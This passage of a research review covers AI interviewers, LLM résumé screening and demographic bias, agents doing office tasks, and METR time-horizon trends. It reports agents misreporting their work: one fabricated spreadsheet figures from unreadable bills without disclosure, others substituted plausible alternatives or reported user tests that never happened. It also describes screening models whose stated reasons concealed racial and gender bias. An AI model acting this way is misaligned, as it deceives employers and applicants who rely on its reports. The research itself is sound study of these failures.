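A model's assistant training probably prepares it better for the first skill than for the second. In an ordinary chat, the user decides the purpose, so a model can usually do its job by answering the latest message well. A model conducting an interview has to keep track of the purpose on its own, often while the other person is talking about something else.

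### What an hour of questions left out

*What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (Su, Liu and Hu, 2026) found a similar gap in interviews about people. A DeepSeek model interviewed 46 adults in writing for about an hour each. It asked ten main questions on subjects such as fears, priorities and relationships, then three to five follow-up questions based on the answers. The participants also answered 25 questions about dilemmas with no correct solution, such as what to do about a friend who keeps cancelling plans. GPT-5 then tried to predict each person's answers.

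| Basis for the prediction | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 with no information about the person | 39.2% |
| GPT-5 with the ten main answers | 39.5% |
| GPT-5 with the whole interview | 40.0% |
| GPT-5 with the interviewer's summary | 38.8% |
| The most common answer among the other participants | 40.7% |

The interview made no reliable difference. To check whether the tailored follow-up questions were at fault, the researchers also asked 26 of the participants four fixed questions. Accuracy was about the same with the tailored questions (40.2%) as with the fixed ones (39.4%).

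Claude Opus 5.5 examined 453 wrong predictions to check whether GPT-5 had overlooked useful passages. In 85% of them, it found nothing in the transcript that distinguished the person's choice from the other options. Knowing the right answer can lead a reader to see too much or too little in a transcript, so Claude also read every transcript without seeing any answers or predictions. It found relevant material for about half of the combinations of person and question. When it chose an option based on that material, it matched the person's answer 35% of the time, while the most common answer matched 48% of the time.

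The follow-up questions did, however, help GPT-5 guess participants' self-reported Myers-Briggs type, one of 16 in a popular personality scheme. Given two guesses per person, it was right for 33% of people when it had only the ten main answers and for 54% when it also had the answers to the follow-ups. Su and colleagues conclude that such interviews reveal people's traits but not the rules they use to make decisions. We can know that a woman values loyalty, for example, without knowing whether she will talk frankly with the unreliable friend or quietly stop calling.

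Missing information explains this result at least as well as missing skill, because the interviewing model did roughly what it was told. Its prompt asked for a complete picture of the participant, with follow-up questions on whatever seemed unclear, inconsistent, emotionally charged or characteristic. Those criteria all concern the answers themselves, and the prompt didn't mention that anyone would use the interview to predict decisions. A useful next test would be to tell the model the purpose, give it a few sample dilemmas, and see whether it asks different questions. That might not be enough, though, because the fixed questions already covered real compromises and broken rules and didn't help.

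Participants' answers may have been too inconsistent for any interviewer to do much better. Five pairs of dilemmas posed the same trade-off in different forms, and participants took the same position on both dilemmas in a pair only 33% of the time. The study had no human interviewers for comparison. Su and colleagues also acknowledge that 46 people are too few to rule out a gain of less than about three percentage points, that the fixed questions came after the dilemmas and drew shorter answers, and that no human checked the models' reading of the transcripts. They also had to change the interviewer from DeepSeek-R1 to DeepSeek-V4 between the two groups of participants.

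### Follow-up questions and rapport in research interviews

Researchers would like to use AI interviewers for surveys because human interviewers are too expensive for hour-long conversations with thousands of people. *Mic Drop or Data Flop?* (Tirumala, Jain and colleagues, 2025) reviews the evidence on voice-based AI interviewers and concludes that they can already handle surveys with fixed questions, but that the evidence on follow-up questions is mixed. Two of the studies it cites found that follow-up questions written by a model led to deeper answers. Another found that models didn't probe enough for personal examples or motives, and in a fourth, GPT-4 did worse than a list of follow-up questions written before the conversation. Three of the four reviewers work at VKL Research and rely partly on their own field study, so they had little reason to be harsh.

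A later experiment suggests that the findings disagree partly because the result depends on what researchers count. In *Can AI interview?*, Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 41 students to a text chat about how they ask for help with their studies, with either a small AI model or a human interviewer with some training. Both kinds of interviewer had the same main questions and could add their own follow-ups. The AI asked an average of 31 questions, compared with 14 for the humans, and collected 65% more text. Answers were almost always on topic in both groups. On a five-point scale for specific detail, the AI's interviews scored 3.6 and the human ones 3.8. That difference could be due to chance, but the sample is too small to rule out a considerable human advantage.

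Students did not always welcome more questions. Five of the 20 students who talked to the AI skipped questions, 22 times in all, while no student with a human interviewer skipped any. The AI often kept probing until it reached its limit, which may have made the later questions feel repetitive, but students may also feel less rude skipping a machine's questions. The results leave out the first day's four AI interviews, which Guven and colleagues discarded because the system repeated questions and once produced long irrelevant passages. The model was far smaller than the leading ones, so a stronger model might well do better.

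Participants in another trial had similar reservations. *AI-Conducted Interviews in Empirical Software Engineering* (2026) reports that 43 of 66 people liked answering at their own pace, but only 13 chose the follow-up questions as having helped them give more detail. Thirteen answers named repetitive questions as a drawback. People could choose several strengths, so not choosing the follow-up questions is only weak evidence that those questions were poor.

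Even less is known about rapport, the trust that makes people willing to talk openly. Tirumala and colleagues found no research on whether AI interviewers can build it, but they recommend them for sensitive subjects like money and sex, where people may be more candid with a machine. Guven and colleagues suspect that human interviewers have a considerable advantage face to face. Their experiment would not have shown this advantage, because everyone typed and nobody began with small talk.

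Voice doesn't necessarily solve this, because most of the systems in the review turn speech into text before passing it to the model. Live transcription gets about 11% of words wrong on average, and the text leaves out the speaker's tone. If the salon owner sighs before saying her staff will be happy with the new software, the model receives her words but not the sigh.

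## Screening job applicants with and without realistic detail

Many applicants are rejected on their résumés and never reach an interview. Screening résumés should suit a language model better than interviewing does, because the model doesn't have to handle interruptions or silences and can read hundreds of résumés. Models are good at finding the qualifications a résumé lists, but much worse at working out what those qualifications imply about the applicant. Their decisions can also depend on an applicant's race or gender in ways that a simple test doesn't reveal.

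### Choosing six interns from 24 résumés

In *AlphaEval*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 94 tasks from the everyday work of seven companies. They spent about a month with each company and tried to keep its requests as vague as the originals. In the eleven HR tasks, agents screened résumés against a job description. The correct answers came from real interview shortlists.

One of these tasks is to screen applicants for an internship at a start-up accelerator. The agent gets the job description, the department's hiring criteria and 24 résumés, some as images. It can check some criteria directly, such as at least one internship of more than three months, but must judge others subjectively, such as a passion for cutting-edge technology. The agent has ten minutes to choose exactly six applicants for a first interview. An HR expert who advised the researchers estimated that a recruiter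 could screen 20 résumés an hour, so all 24 would take a little over an hour.

The score combines the share of the agent's picks that are on the company's shortlist, $P$, with the share of the shortlist that the agent found, $R$:

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

If the company also chose six people, $P$ and $R$ are equal, and an agent with three correct names scores 0.5. The pass mark is 0.6, so the agent needs four correct names to pass. Six names drawn at random would include 1.5 correct ones on average, for a score of 0.25.

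Lu and colleagues tested 14 combinations of six models and four agent products, such as Claude Code and Cursor. The average score on the HR tasks was 30.0 out of 100, the lowest of the six fields. The best combination, Cursor with Claude Opus 4.6, scored 38.91. In the internship task, a score of 30 would mean fewer than two correct names out of six. If the other ten tasks have similar proportions, the average agent did little better than chance.

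### Facts and judgements

The agents could extract facts about qualifications but had trouble inferring soft skills. They scored two to three times higher on tasks with countable criteria, such as five years of Python or a particular certificate, than on tasks that needed an overall judgement of something like leadership potential. A recruiter infers leadership from indirect evidence, such as the size of an applicant's projects and who was responsible for the results. Luna also relied on an easily checked criterion when it turned down computer science students because they had no retail experience.

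Lu and colleagues also found that agents changed their standards partway through a batch, and that rankings got worse as batches got longer. An agent might give more weight to technical depth in one applicant and to breadth of experience in the next. It judged each résumé separately, but a strong applicant near the start could still inflate the scores of those who came later.

Better software might fix some of this, such as by making the model score every résumé on the same criteria and applying fixed weights to the scores. The way the question is asked also affects the verdict. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, gave four models 210 résumés for 14 jobs and asked for the verdict in six ways. Numerical scores generally reflected differences in qualifications better than pass-or-fail verdicts did. When the models compared two résumés, their choice depended partly on which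 one came first, so side-by-side comparison doesn't easily fix shifting standards.

Poor judgment by the agents may not fully explain their low scores. A shortlist records what one company's recruiters decided, and another recruiter with the same 24 résumés might choose a different six. Recruiters probably disagree more about passion for technology than about the length of an internship, so even an excellent judge would score lower on the vaguer tasks. The companies' staff also tended to leave out requirements that seemed obvious to them, so some of the failures may come from missing information.

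Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, avoided this problem by creating pairs of résumés in which they knew which applicant was better qualified. They used language models to write résumés that met the requirements of real job adverts, then made better versions by adding preferred qualifications and worse ones by removing required ones. Even Claude Sonnet 4, an older model from 2025, chose the better-qualified applicant in 96% of pairs, so the agents in AlphaEval probably struggled more with inference and unwritten preferences than with reading.

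Castleman and colleagues also tested the models on pairs of equally qualified applicants, with the option of choosing neither, but the models often chose one anyway. When applicants are equally qualified, an irrelevant detail such as a name can determine the choice.

### Adding the company to the prompt

Researchers usually test for discrimination by giving a model two copies of a résumé that differ only in the name and perhaps the pronouns. Earlier tests of this kind suggested that simply telling the model not to discriminate was enough to remove most bias. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, repeated such a test and then made it more like real hiring.

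They took about 110 résumés of IT workers and gave them names that suggested a Black or white man or woman. The model acted as a screening agent and decided whether to interview the applicant. Its prompt always included one of four instructions against bias, from a brief legal reminder to several paragraphs on fair hiring, and the main results average over all four. For race, the gap in interview rates is

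$$\Delta(c)=P(\text{interview}\mid\text{Black},c)-P(\text{interview}\mid\text{white},c)$$

where $c$ is everything in the prompt apart from the applicant's identity. With bare résumés and a generic job, four open models all had gaps of less than 2 percentage points.

The researchers then told the models that the job was at Meta, listed three locations and added a description of the company's culture from its careers page. Although none of this was about the applicant, the gap for Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 points to 11. Three leading commercial models of the time, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. Across all the tests, the gaps reached 12 points, and some combinations of model, company and instruction reached 15. The gaps consistently favoured Black applicants over white ones and women over men. Descriptions of General Motors and Palantir produced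 gaps in the same direction.

Mistral Small invited about 40% of applicants to interview when it had the company details. The 11-point gap means it invited roughly 45 of every 100 applicants with Black names and 34 of every 100 applicants with white names and the same careers.

Removing the names doesn't necessarily solve this. In another test, the researchers left out the names and added membership of a college's alumni network. The models favoured applicants from Howard and Morehouse, two historically Black institutions, over those from Georgetown and Emory.

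### The same career with different reasons

With the Meta description, the commercial models showed no measurable gap when they had to give a short explanation before deciding. But the gap came back when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of applicants. So an employer who tested the first prompt and then made hiring more selective would have been wrong to rely on that test.

Reading the explanations wouldn't have helped much either. Karvonen and Marks searched them for mentions of race or gender, by keyword and with GPT-4o, and found none. They also examined Claude 4 Sonnet's longer reasoning for 63 résumés on which its decision changed with the applicant's identity, and found no mention of race or gender there.

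In one of these cases, the applicant had about 20 years of IT experience, mostly in the military, and a degree in electrical engineering. The model gave the applicant an interview when the name was Tamika Williams, citing transferable core IT skills, but not when it was Todd Baker, partly because he had no experience at a modern technology company. Both responses mentioned the military background and a résumé that could be more polished, but the model gave these weaknesses more weight for Todd.

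Either decision would look sensible to a recruiter who saw only that one, because both reasons were plausible. The bias was visible only when someone compared the two decisions. In the kind of human review that PSG used with Anna, a recruiter checks one applicant at a time, so they can notice a bad reason but would miss this bias.

### Why did the gap appear?

Meta's careers page included phrases about people from all backgrounds and the need for different voices, which might have encouraged the models to favour some groups. Karvonen and Marks removed these phrases, and the gaps stayed about the same size.

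Another possible explanation is that the model simulates a character. It may act as a neutral assistant when the job is generic, but imitate a Meta screener when the job is at Meta, including any preferences it predicts that screener would have. The similar result for a Palantir job in Texas is some evidence against this, unless the models predict the same preferences there. A better test would include employers in countries such as China or India, where a model might predict different preferences.

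A reader commenting on *Race and gender bias as an example of unfaithful chain of thought*, a forum post about the experiments, suggests assistant training as the cause instead. Developers mainly faced pressure from people worried about discrimination against minorities, so erring in the other direction may have been safer for them. This could explain why the gaps favoured Black applicants and women, but not why they appeared only with more detail.

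Part of the answer may be that the models became stricter. In the simple setting, Mistral Small invited 87% of applicants, so most of them got an interview whatever their name was. Suppose the model gives each résumé a score, the scores follow a bell curve, and a certain kind of name adds a small amount $\delta$. The gap is then approximately

$$\Delta\approx\delta\,\varphi(z)$$

where $\varphi(z)$ is the height of the curve at the score an applicant needs for an interview. The curve is highest in the middle, where many applicants are close to the cut-off and a small bonus can change the decision. It is about 1.8 times as high at a 40% interview rate as at 87%. The same hidden preference would therefore turn a 2-point gap into one of about 3.6 points. That is a noticeable increase, but still far from 11, so the company details must have done something more.

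### Editing the model

Since instructions had failed, Karvonen and Marks tried to change how the model represents applicants. As a model reads, each of its layers turns every token into a long list of numbers, called an activation. The researchers gave the models artificial descriptions of people from two groups, averaged the activations for each group, and used the difference to find the direction $u$ that separates them. They then moved every activation $v$ to the midpoint $b$ along that direction:

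$$v'=v-\big(\langle v,u\rangle-b\big)u$$

Here $\langle v,u\rangle$ measures how far $v$ lies along $u$. After the change this value is $b$ for every applicant, so the model can't use it to tell the groups apart. The rest of the activation doesn't change.

In the four open models, this reduced the gaps to below 2.5 points in every test and usually below 1. It also worked for college affiliations, although the researchers hadn't used any colleges to find the direction. The models' scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by between 0.1 and 3.7 points.

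The edit also seems to have made one model, Gemma-3 12B, more lenient in general. Its overall interview rate rose from 53.5% to 67.0%. Raising the less favoured group to the level of the other would have added at most about 5.5 points, because none of the four models' gaps in this setting exceeded 11. The edit also requires access to a model's internal numbers, which an employer who pays for a commercial model usually doesn't have.

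### Newer models and other decisions

Later tests have found smaller gaps. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested 14 models, each on more than 24,000 pairs of applicant profiles. GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, favoured white names by 2.12 points. The 13 later models either showed no clear gap or favoured Black names, by at most 3.01 points. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no clear gap for race or gender. These results are consistent with assistant training having reversed an older bias, but the researchers did not test the effect of training.

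The prompts in this test named real companies and locations, so a company's name alone doesn't seem to produce a large gap in most recent models. But the prompts didn't describe company culture or tell the models to be highly selective, so we can't tell whether the newer models would pass the harder test. Roy and colleagues also found little or no bias from names, including Indian surnames associated with particular castes.

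A model that is fair about interviews may still be unfair about pay, which an employer who checked only interview decisions would miss. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) asked five models to estimate salaries for 2,484 résumés in male and female versions, first as a regular recruiter and then as a senior HR expert. In all ten combinations of model and role, the average estimate was 0.98% to 2.82% higher for the male versions. Part of this difference came from the wording of the résumés, which more often described women as "understanding" and men as "technical". DeepSeek-V3.1 favoured women for interviews in Gao and colleagues' test, while the DeepSeek model here estimated higher pay for men.

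### Interview transcripts from two countries

Real applicants from different groups also differ in more than their names. In *Invisible Filters* (2025), Rao, Venkatesan and colleagues had GPT-4o and Gemini Flash 1.5 score interview transcripts from about 100 job seekers in India and about 100 in the UK and Ireland. They first replaced names, cities and organisations with placeholders. On a five-point scale, GPT-4o's median score for how employable the person seemed was 2.75 for the Indian transcripts and 3.25 for the UK and Irish ones. For storytelling, the medians were 2 and 3. Differences in vocabulary, sentence length and readability didn't fully explain the gaps.

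The researchers then added names suggesting different genders, regions and castes to 50 of the Indian transcripts. The names did not reliably change GPT-4o's scores. Someone who only swapped names would have concluded that the model was fair, even though it scored the Indian transcripts lower when they had no names in them.

The lower scores were not necessarily unfair. The Indian participants were all students aged 18 to 23, while half of the other group were 30 or older and may have had more work experience to talk about. The other group were also all native English speakers, and the speech recognition software may have made more mistakes with Indian accents. To separate bias from differences in answer quality, researchers could match the groups by age and experience and ask recruiters from both countries to score the same transcripts.

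### Testing the screener an employer will use

Gao and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act classes recruitment systems as high-risk, which brings duties such as conformity assessments and continuous monitoring. A 2026 amendment postponed the duties for these systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas.

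The gap $\Delta(c)$ depends on the whole prompt, so a developer's test with a generic job measures it for a prompt that no employer will use. The experiments by Karvonen and Marks show that an employer needs to test the system with the job description and instructions it will actually use, and with about the same share of applicants invited to interview. The employer also needs to repeat the test when any of these change, even if the model stays the same. Even Karvonen and Marks's more realistic prompts usually lacked a detailed job description, so their figures don't predict the gap at any particular company.

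Such a test also needs enough résumés. Suppose that changing the name changes the decision for 10% of pairs. With $n$ pairs, the standard error of the measured gap is about $\sqrt{0.10/n}$. For 100 pairs this is 3.2 points, so the employer could distinguish only gaps above about 6 points from chance. To detect a 3-point gap, the employer would need about 440 pairs.

Even a screener that treats everyone equally may choose the wrong people. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* warns against using success at one level as evidence of success at another. A model can extract every qualification correctly and still produce a poor shortlist, and a shortlist that matches the recruiters' own may still contain people who would do the job badly. Finding out how well people do the job requires following those who were hired, as PSG did for the first month.

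## AI agents doing unfamiliar office work

AI agents that start work in an unfamiliar office make many of the same mistakes that language models make in interviewing and screening. They often don't ask for information they need, or they make it up, and they report their results in terms that nobody else can follow. Interviewing and screening may be unusually hard for a model because they involve judging people, but most office work involves files, figures and reports, which ought to suit a model better.

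Developers have since replaced most of the models in these tests. The older results still help show how agents fail, but only the newest are much use for estimating how often today's agents fail.

### A simulated first day

*The Agent's First Day* (Fu, Mei and colleagues, 2026) describes Trainee-Bench, a test in which an agent plays a new intern at a fictional company. The agent gets two to six tasks with different deadlines. It may have to interrupt an audit of transactions to attend a meeting, where it may first learn of another assignment.

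Each task description leaves out something important, such as a manual, a password or an instruction that a colleague gives only in conversation. The agent has to find it by searching the company's files or asking colleagues. The software builds the tasks from 181 templates and changes the names, file locations and figures each time, so a model can't have memorised the answers.

Fu and colleagues score the agents in two ways. The success rate counts only tasks that the agent finished completely. The checkpoint score also gives credit for partial progress:

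$$S=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{c_i}{C_i}$$

Here $N$ is the number of tasks, $C_i$ the number of checkpoints in task $i$, and $c_i$ the number the agent passed. An agent that passes three of four checkpoints in every task scores 0.75 but has a success rate of zero.

In January 2026, Google's Gemini 3 Flash did best, finishing 35% of the tasks with a checkpoint score of 0.63. GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 both finished 23%. A later revision added the Chinese model GLM-5, which finished 45%. All four models now have successors.

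The models did much worse on hard tasks, which hid more of the information. Claude Sonnet 4 finished 37% of the easy tasks but only 8% of the hard ones. The hard tasks also took more steps, and some required optimisation, so the hidden information can't explain the whole drop. But when Fu and colleagues sorted the tasks by the ability they tested, all six models in that comparison scored worst or second-worst on finding things out. GPT-4o scored 0.70 on managing its time, which included turning up to meetings, and 0.34 on finding things out, which included asking who could help.

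An agent's success probably depends more on looking in the right place than on thoroughness. Fu and colleagues think that success requires thoroughness, because Gemini 3 Flash used its tools 232 times per scenario, compared with 62 for GPT-5.1. I doubt this because GLM-5 did better than Gemini with only 79 uses.

### Planning an advertising campaign

One of the hard tasks is to plan a week of advertising in a city. In Fu and colleagues' example, the agent has $10,000 to reach college students in Beijing. It asks Sarah Thomas, a marketing manager, which channels would reach the most students. She just refers it to the Ads Strategy Handbook and says where to find the file. The agent also needs a map showing where the students are and a list of advertising channels. Sarah knows where these are too, but she tells the agent only if it asks.

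The agent then has to read the density of students off the map, work out how many people each channel would reach, and choose the best combination it can afford. If channel $i$ costs $c_i$ and reaches $e_i$ people, the problem is

$$\max_{x}\sum_i e_i x_i\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_i c_i x_i\le 10{,}000,\qquad x_i\in\{0,1\}$$

where $x_i$ is 1 if the agent buys the channel and 0 if it doesn't. Mathematicians call this a knapsack problem, and the obvious approach can go badly wrong. Imagine that a billboard costs $6,000 and reaches 66,000 students, while a radio advert and a set of posters cost $5,000 each and reach 50,000 students each. The billboard is the best value per dollar, but buying it leaves too little for either of the others. Radio and posters together reach 100,000.

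To see where GPT-4o went wrong, Fu and colleagues ran this task with different hints.

| Help that GPT-4o received | Checkpoint score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.31 |
| The correct density figures | 0.62 |
| Advice to treat the task as a knapsack problem | 0.85 |
| Both | 1.00 |

With the advice alone, GPT-4o applied the right method to figures it had misread from the map. It could evidently apply the method for knapsack problems once someone named the problem, but it hadn't recognised on its own that the advertising plan was one. Of the four explanations for such failures, missing practice fits this case best, since a media planner who had spent a few budgets would recognise the type of problem.

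Another task was to plan a team outing. GPT-4o scored 0.17 because it picked a date when some people weren't free. Given the valid dates and the necessary files, it scored 0.72. Further hints, including a complete strategy, made no difference, because it kept getting the final calculations wrong. Newer models are much better at writing programs to do such calculations, so this part of the result is probably the most outdated.

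Fu and colleagues also gave agents feedback on their first day's work, then a second day of the same kinds of tasks. One agent learned from the feedback that it should have asked HR who maintained the company website, told that person about the problem it had found, and got authorisation from an engineering manager. A human trainee could take a general lesson from this about finding out who is responsible. But the agents' average scores fell on the second day, from 0.42 to 0.36 for GPT-4o and from 0.36 to 0.33 for DeepSeek-R1. The agents had made notes about the particular checkpoints they missed on the first day, and on the second day they often missed different ones.

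### People and agents on the same tasks

Trainee-Bench had no human interns for comparison. In *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025) gave people and agents the same 16 tasks, including checking attendance records, writing a job description for new graduates, preparing a financial report and designing a company's web page. For each task, they hired three professionals through the freelance site Upwork and ran four agents: ChatGPT Agent, Manus, and the open-source OpenHands with either GPT-4o or Claude Sonnet 4.

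The agents followed much the same broad steps as the people but did almost everything by writing programs, even the design work. Wang and colleagues report that the agents' success rates were "32.5–49.5% lower" than the humans', which could mean percent or percentage points. If people had succeeded 80% of the time, the agents would have succeeded 40% to 54% of the time on the first reading and 30.5% to 47.5% on the second. The agents did considerably worse either way, but developers have since replaced the underlying models.

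The way the agents failed is more worrying than how often they failed. One agent had to copy data from images of bills into a spreadsheet, which was trivial for the people. It couldn't extract the data, so it made up plausible numbers and delivered the spreadsheet without saying so. Another agent had trouble extracting figures from company reports it had received as PDFs, so it found the reports online and used those files instead. This did little harm because the reports were public, but an agent couldn't do the same for a private document such as a firm's payroll file.

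For *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?* (2025), Roig, who works for the company behind the benchmark, read 900 records of three older models working with files and databases. When a task mentioned something that did not exist, the models sometimes substituted a plausible alternative, much as HurumoAI's agents had reported on user tests that never took place.

Wang and colleagues suspect that training encourages this by rewarding an agent for producing a result without checking how it got there. If so, it would be one of the assistant habits, since people prefer a finished spreadsheet to an admission of failure. The agent was able to read the bills. When the researchers gave it a description of how a person had done the task, it went through the bills one at a time and got the spreadsheet right.

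The same kind of description did not help with a data analysis task, in which the agent got stuck looking for files in the company's file system. Once a person had collected the files, the agent did the analysis correctly, and the work took 68.7% less time than it took a person alone. Better software around the model might therefore have been enough to prevent the failure.

People also did useful things that nobody had asked for. Two of the three people who designed the web page made it work on phones and tablets as well as laptops, while all the agents' pages suited only a laptop. The instructions did not mention phones, but a company wants its customers to be able to read its web page, and many of them will be on a phone.

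### What the speed is worth

On tasks that both completed, the agents took 88.3% less time than the people. The people charged an average of $24.79 per task, while OpenHands cost $0.94 with GPT-4o and $2.39 with Claude Sonnet 4.

These savings shrink when someone has to check the work. Suppose an agent charges $a$ per task and succeeds with probability $p$, a person spends $v$ on checking each result, and someone charging $h$ redoes every failure. The average cost is

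$$a+v+(1-p)h$$

With $a=2.39$, $h=24.79$ and an illustrative success rate of 40%, this comes to $17.26 plus the cost of checking. The agent saves money only if checking costs less than $7.53, or about 30% of what a person charges for the whole task. Checking a web page might cost less than that, but checking a spreadsheet of bills requires someone to read the bills, which is most of the job. If the agent reported that it couldn't read the bills, its employer wouldn't have to pay for this check.

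Wang and colleagues found some evidence of this among the people they hired. Those who used AI for individual steps worked 24.3% faster than those who used none, while those who left the whole task to AI took 17.7% longer, partly because they had to check and repair its work. But the group that left the whole task to AI included only about three of the 48 workers, judging by the paper's percentages, and they may also have been less skilled.

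### Replies that only the agent understands

Even when an agent does the work correctly, the person who asked for it may not be able to use the answer. In *Measuring and Reducing Unusable Replies of LLM Agents*, Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026) had eight models work on two research projects and two business projects. In each project, a scripted user sent each model 15 requests over three sessions, for 480 replies in all.

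The researchers compare what the user has seen with what the agent has seen. The user has seen the requests, any files they supplied, and the agent's earlier replies. The agent has also seen its search results, its notes, and the output of its programs. A reply has an information gap if it includes something that isn't explained in the reply itself or in the material the user has seen. A reply fails if it has an information gap, doesn't answer the request, or is in the wrong language.

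One user wanted a small language model to answer questions about long documents and asked for a few promising directions. After 41 tool calls, Claude Opus 5 replied with results that matched "R07's stated failure mode". R07 was the search tool's label for a research paper. The user had never seen the search results, so the label meant nothing to them.

To judge the replies, Jiang and colleagues had another model take the user's place, list what the user would need to know, and look for the answers. Five human annotators labelled 300 replies. The model agreed with the annotators' majority label on 82% of those replies, about as well as individual annotators agreed with the others.

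Of the 480 replies, 258 (54%) failed, and 222 of those had at least one information gap. About 46% of the failed replies referred to material the user hadn't seen, and 42% used a label the agent had invented while working. Only 28% failed to answer the request. Users were less likely to understand the agent after it had done more work, with a failure rate of 40% after one or two rounds of tool use and 70% after three or more.

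An agent can fail to consider what the other person knows, which is one of the six kinds of contextual awareness. Suppose an HR manager asks an agent why so many staff are off sick. The agent sorts the staff into groups, names one C2, and reports that absences are highest in C2 without explaining the label. The manager could ask what C2 means, but if she assumes it is the second night shift, she may change the wrong rota.

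People also forget what others don't know, especially after working alone for a week, but they can usually remember who was at a meeting or received a file. An agent reads everything in one long text, with the user's messages next to its own notes. It could work out who has seen what, but it can write a fluent sentence without doing so. It is also very likely to reuse a label that appears dozens of times in its notes. More than half of the invented labels had first appeared in the agent's own files, stored notes or tool commands.

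Missing information about their readers explained only a small part of the agents' failures. When Jiang and colleagues told the agents that the user had seen only the messages, the failure rate fell only from 52% to 50%. It fell to 43% when they instead listed what a reply must contain, including a definition of every unfamiliar name. The agents were able to explain their terms but often failed to recognize when an explanation was needed.

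GPT-5.6 Sol failed on 30% of its replies, never because of an invented label, while Claude Opus 5 failed on 82%. Both models have since had successors. The scripted users sent the same requests whatever the agent wrote, whereas a real manager would probably complain about the first R07 and get clearer replies afterwards.

Keeping information confidential is part of the models' weakest area on CoworkerBench. It takes a similar skill, because an agent has to track who already knows something before deciding whether to mention it.

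### Work judged by an employer's standard

Most tests of office work use invented companies, but Epoch AI, a research group that studies progress in AI, gave models tasks that its own staff do regularly. It graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of employees.

*The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes a first round in October that tested six models on 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led that round with an average score of 65%. Newer versions have replaced both models.

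Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that in a second round in November, none of six recent models met Epoch's standard for its own staff on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 still did most of what the graders were looking for, averaging 82%, while GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%. Two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as a contractor would, which is useful even though it falls below the staff standard.

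The models did less well on research tasks. They reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts, and had trouble picking out the most important findings. A research article can have correct figures, neat charts and clear sentences and still be of little use if its most important result is hard to find. This helps explain how a model can score 82% on average without completing any task to the required standard.

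The models also preferred their own output to better work by people. That makes their other weaknesses harder to fix, because a model that overrates its first draft is less likely to revise it or ask for help.

Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie on Epoch's index of general capability, which combines many benchmarks, but they were 17 points apart on this work, a difference an employer would miss by relying on the index. Epoch is a single research group, though, and another employer might rank the two models differently. The models may have fallen short partly because they lacked information, since Epoch's staff know from experience what their colleagues want in an article.

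### Will better general models close the gap?

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, has the best-known evidence that models will soon manage much longer pieces of work. It measures a model's time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time. The length of a task is the time a skilled person needs for it. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues report that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate they grow about tenfold in a year:

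$$2^{12/3.6}\approx 10$$

The time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. The best public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

This doesn't mean that a model can be left alone with any task shorter than 27 hours. A simple curve for the chance of success on a task of length $t$, when the horizon is $h$, is

$$p(t)=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $\beta$ determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If $\beta$ were 1, a model with a 27-hour horizon would succeed 90% of the time on three-hour tasks, but reach 99% only on tasks of about 16 minutes. The value of $\beta$ is only illustrative, but an employer usually needs a success rate well above 50%, and the tasks that meet it will be much shorter than the headline figure.

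The length of the horizon is also less certain than its growth rate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a plausible systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. The doubling time is less affected because an error that doubles every horizon doesn't change it. An error that grew with task difficulty would change it. For example, METR may have used more skilled people for the harder tasks, in which case the human times for those tasks would be too short and progress would be faster than it looks.

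Computer scientists Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan accept that models will keep improving quickly. But in their November 2026 essay *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, they see a "growing chasm" between performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. They expect the speed of AI's effects on the world to depend more on changes in people and organisations than on changes in capability.

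METR's own results give this argument some support. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI and that its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But METR found that models are also improving on tasks that are hard to score.

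The two sides disagree mainly about how far training on checkable tasks carries over to other work. Reinforcement learning has helped most in coding and mathematics, where a program can check each answer within seconds. It is much harder to use when nobody can define success precisely or when the result takes a long time to appear, and both are true of hiring.

The gap between checkable and open-ended work can widen even while models improve quickly at office work. If the time horizon for checkable work doubles every 3.6 months and the horizon for open-ended work doubles every 7.2 months, then after a year the first has grown about tenfold and the second about threefold, so the ratio between them has roughly tripled. An employer needs a model that is good enough for the job, however far its performance there lags behind its coding.

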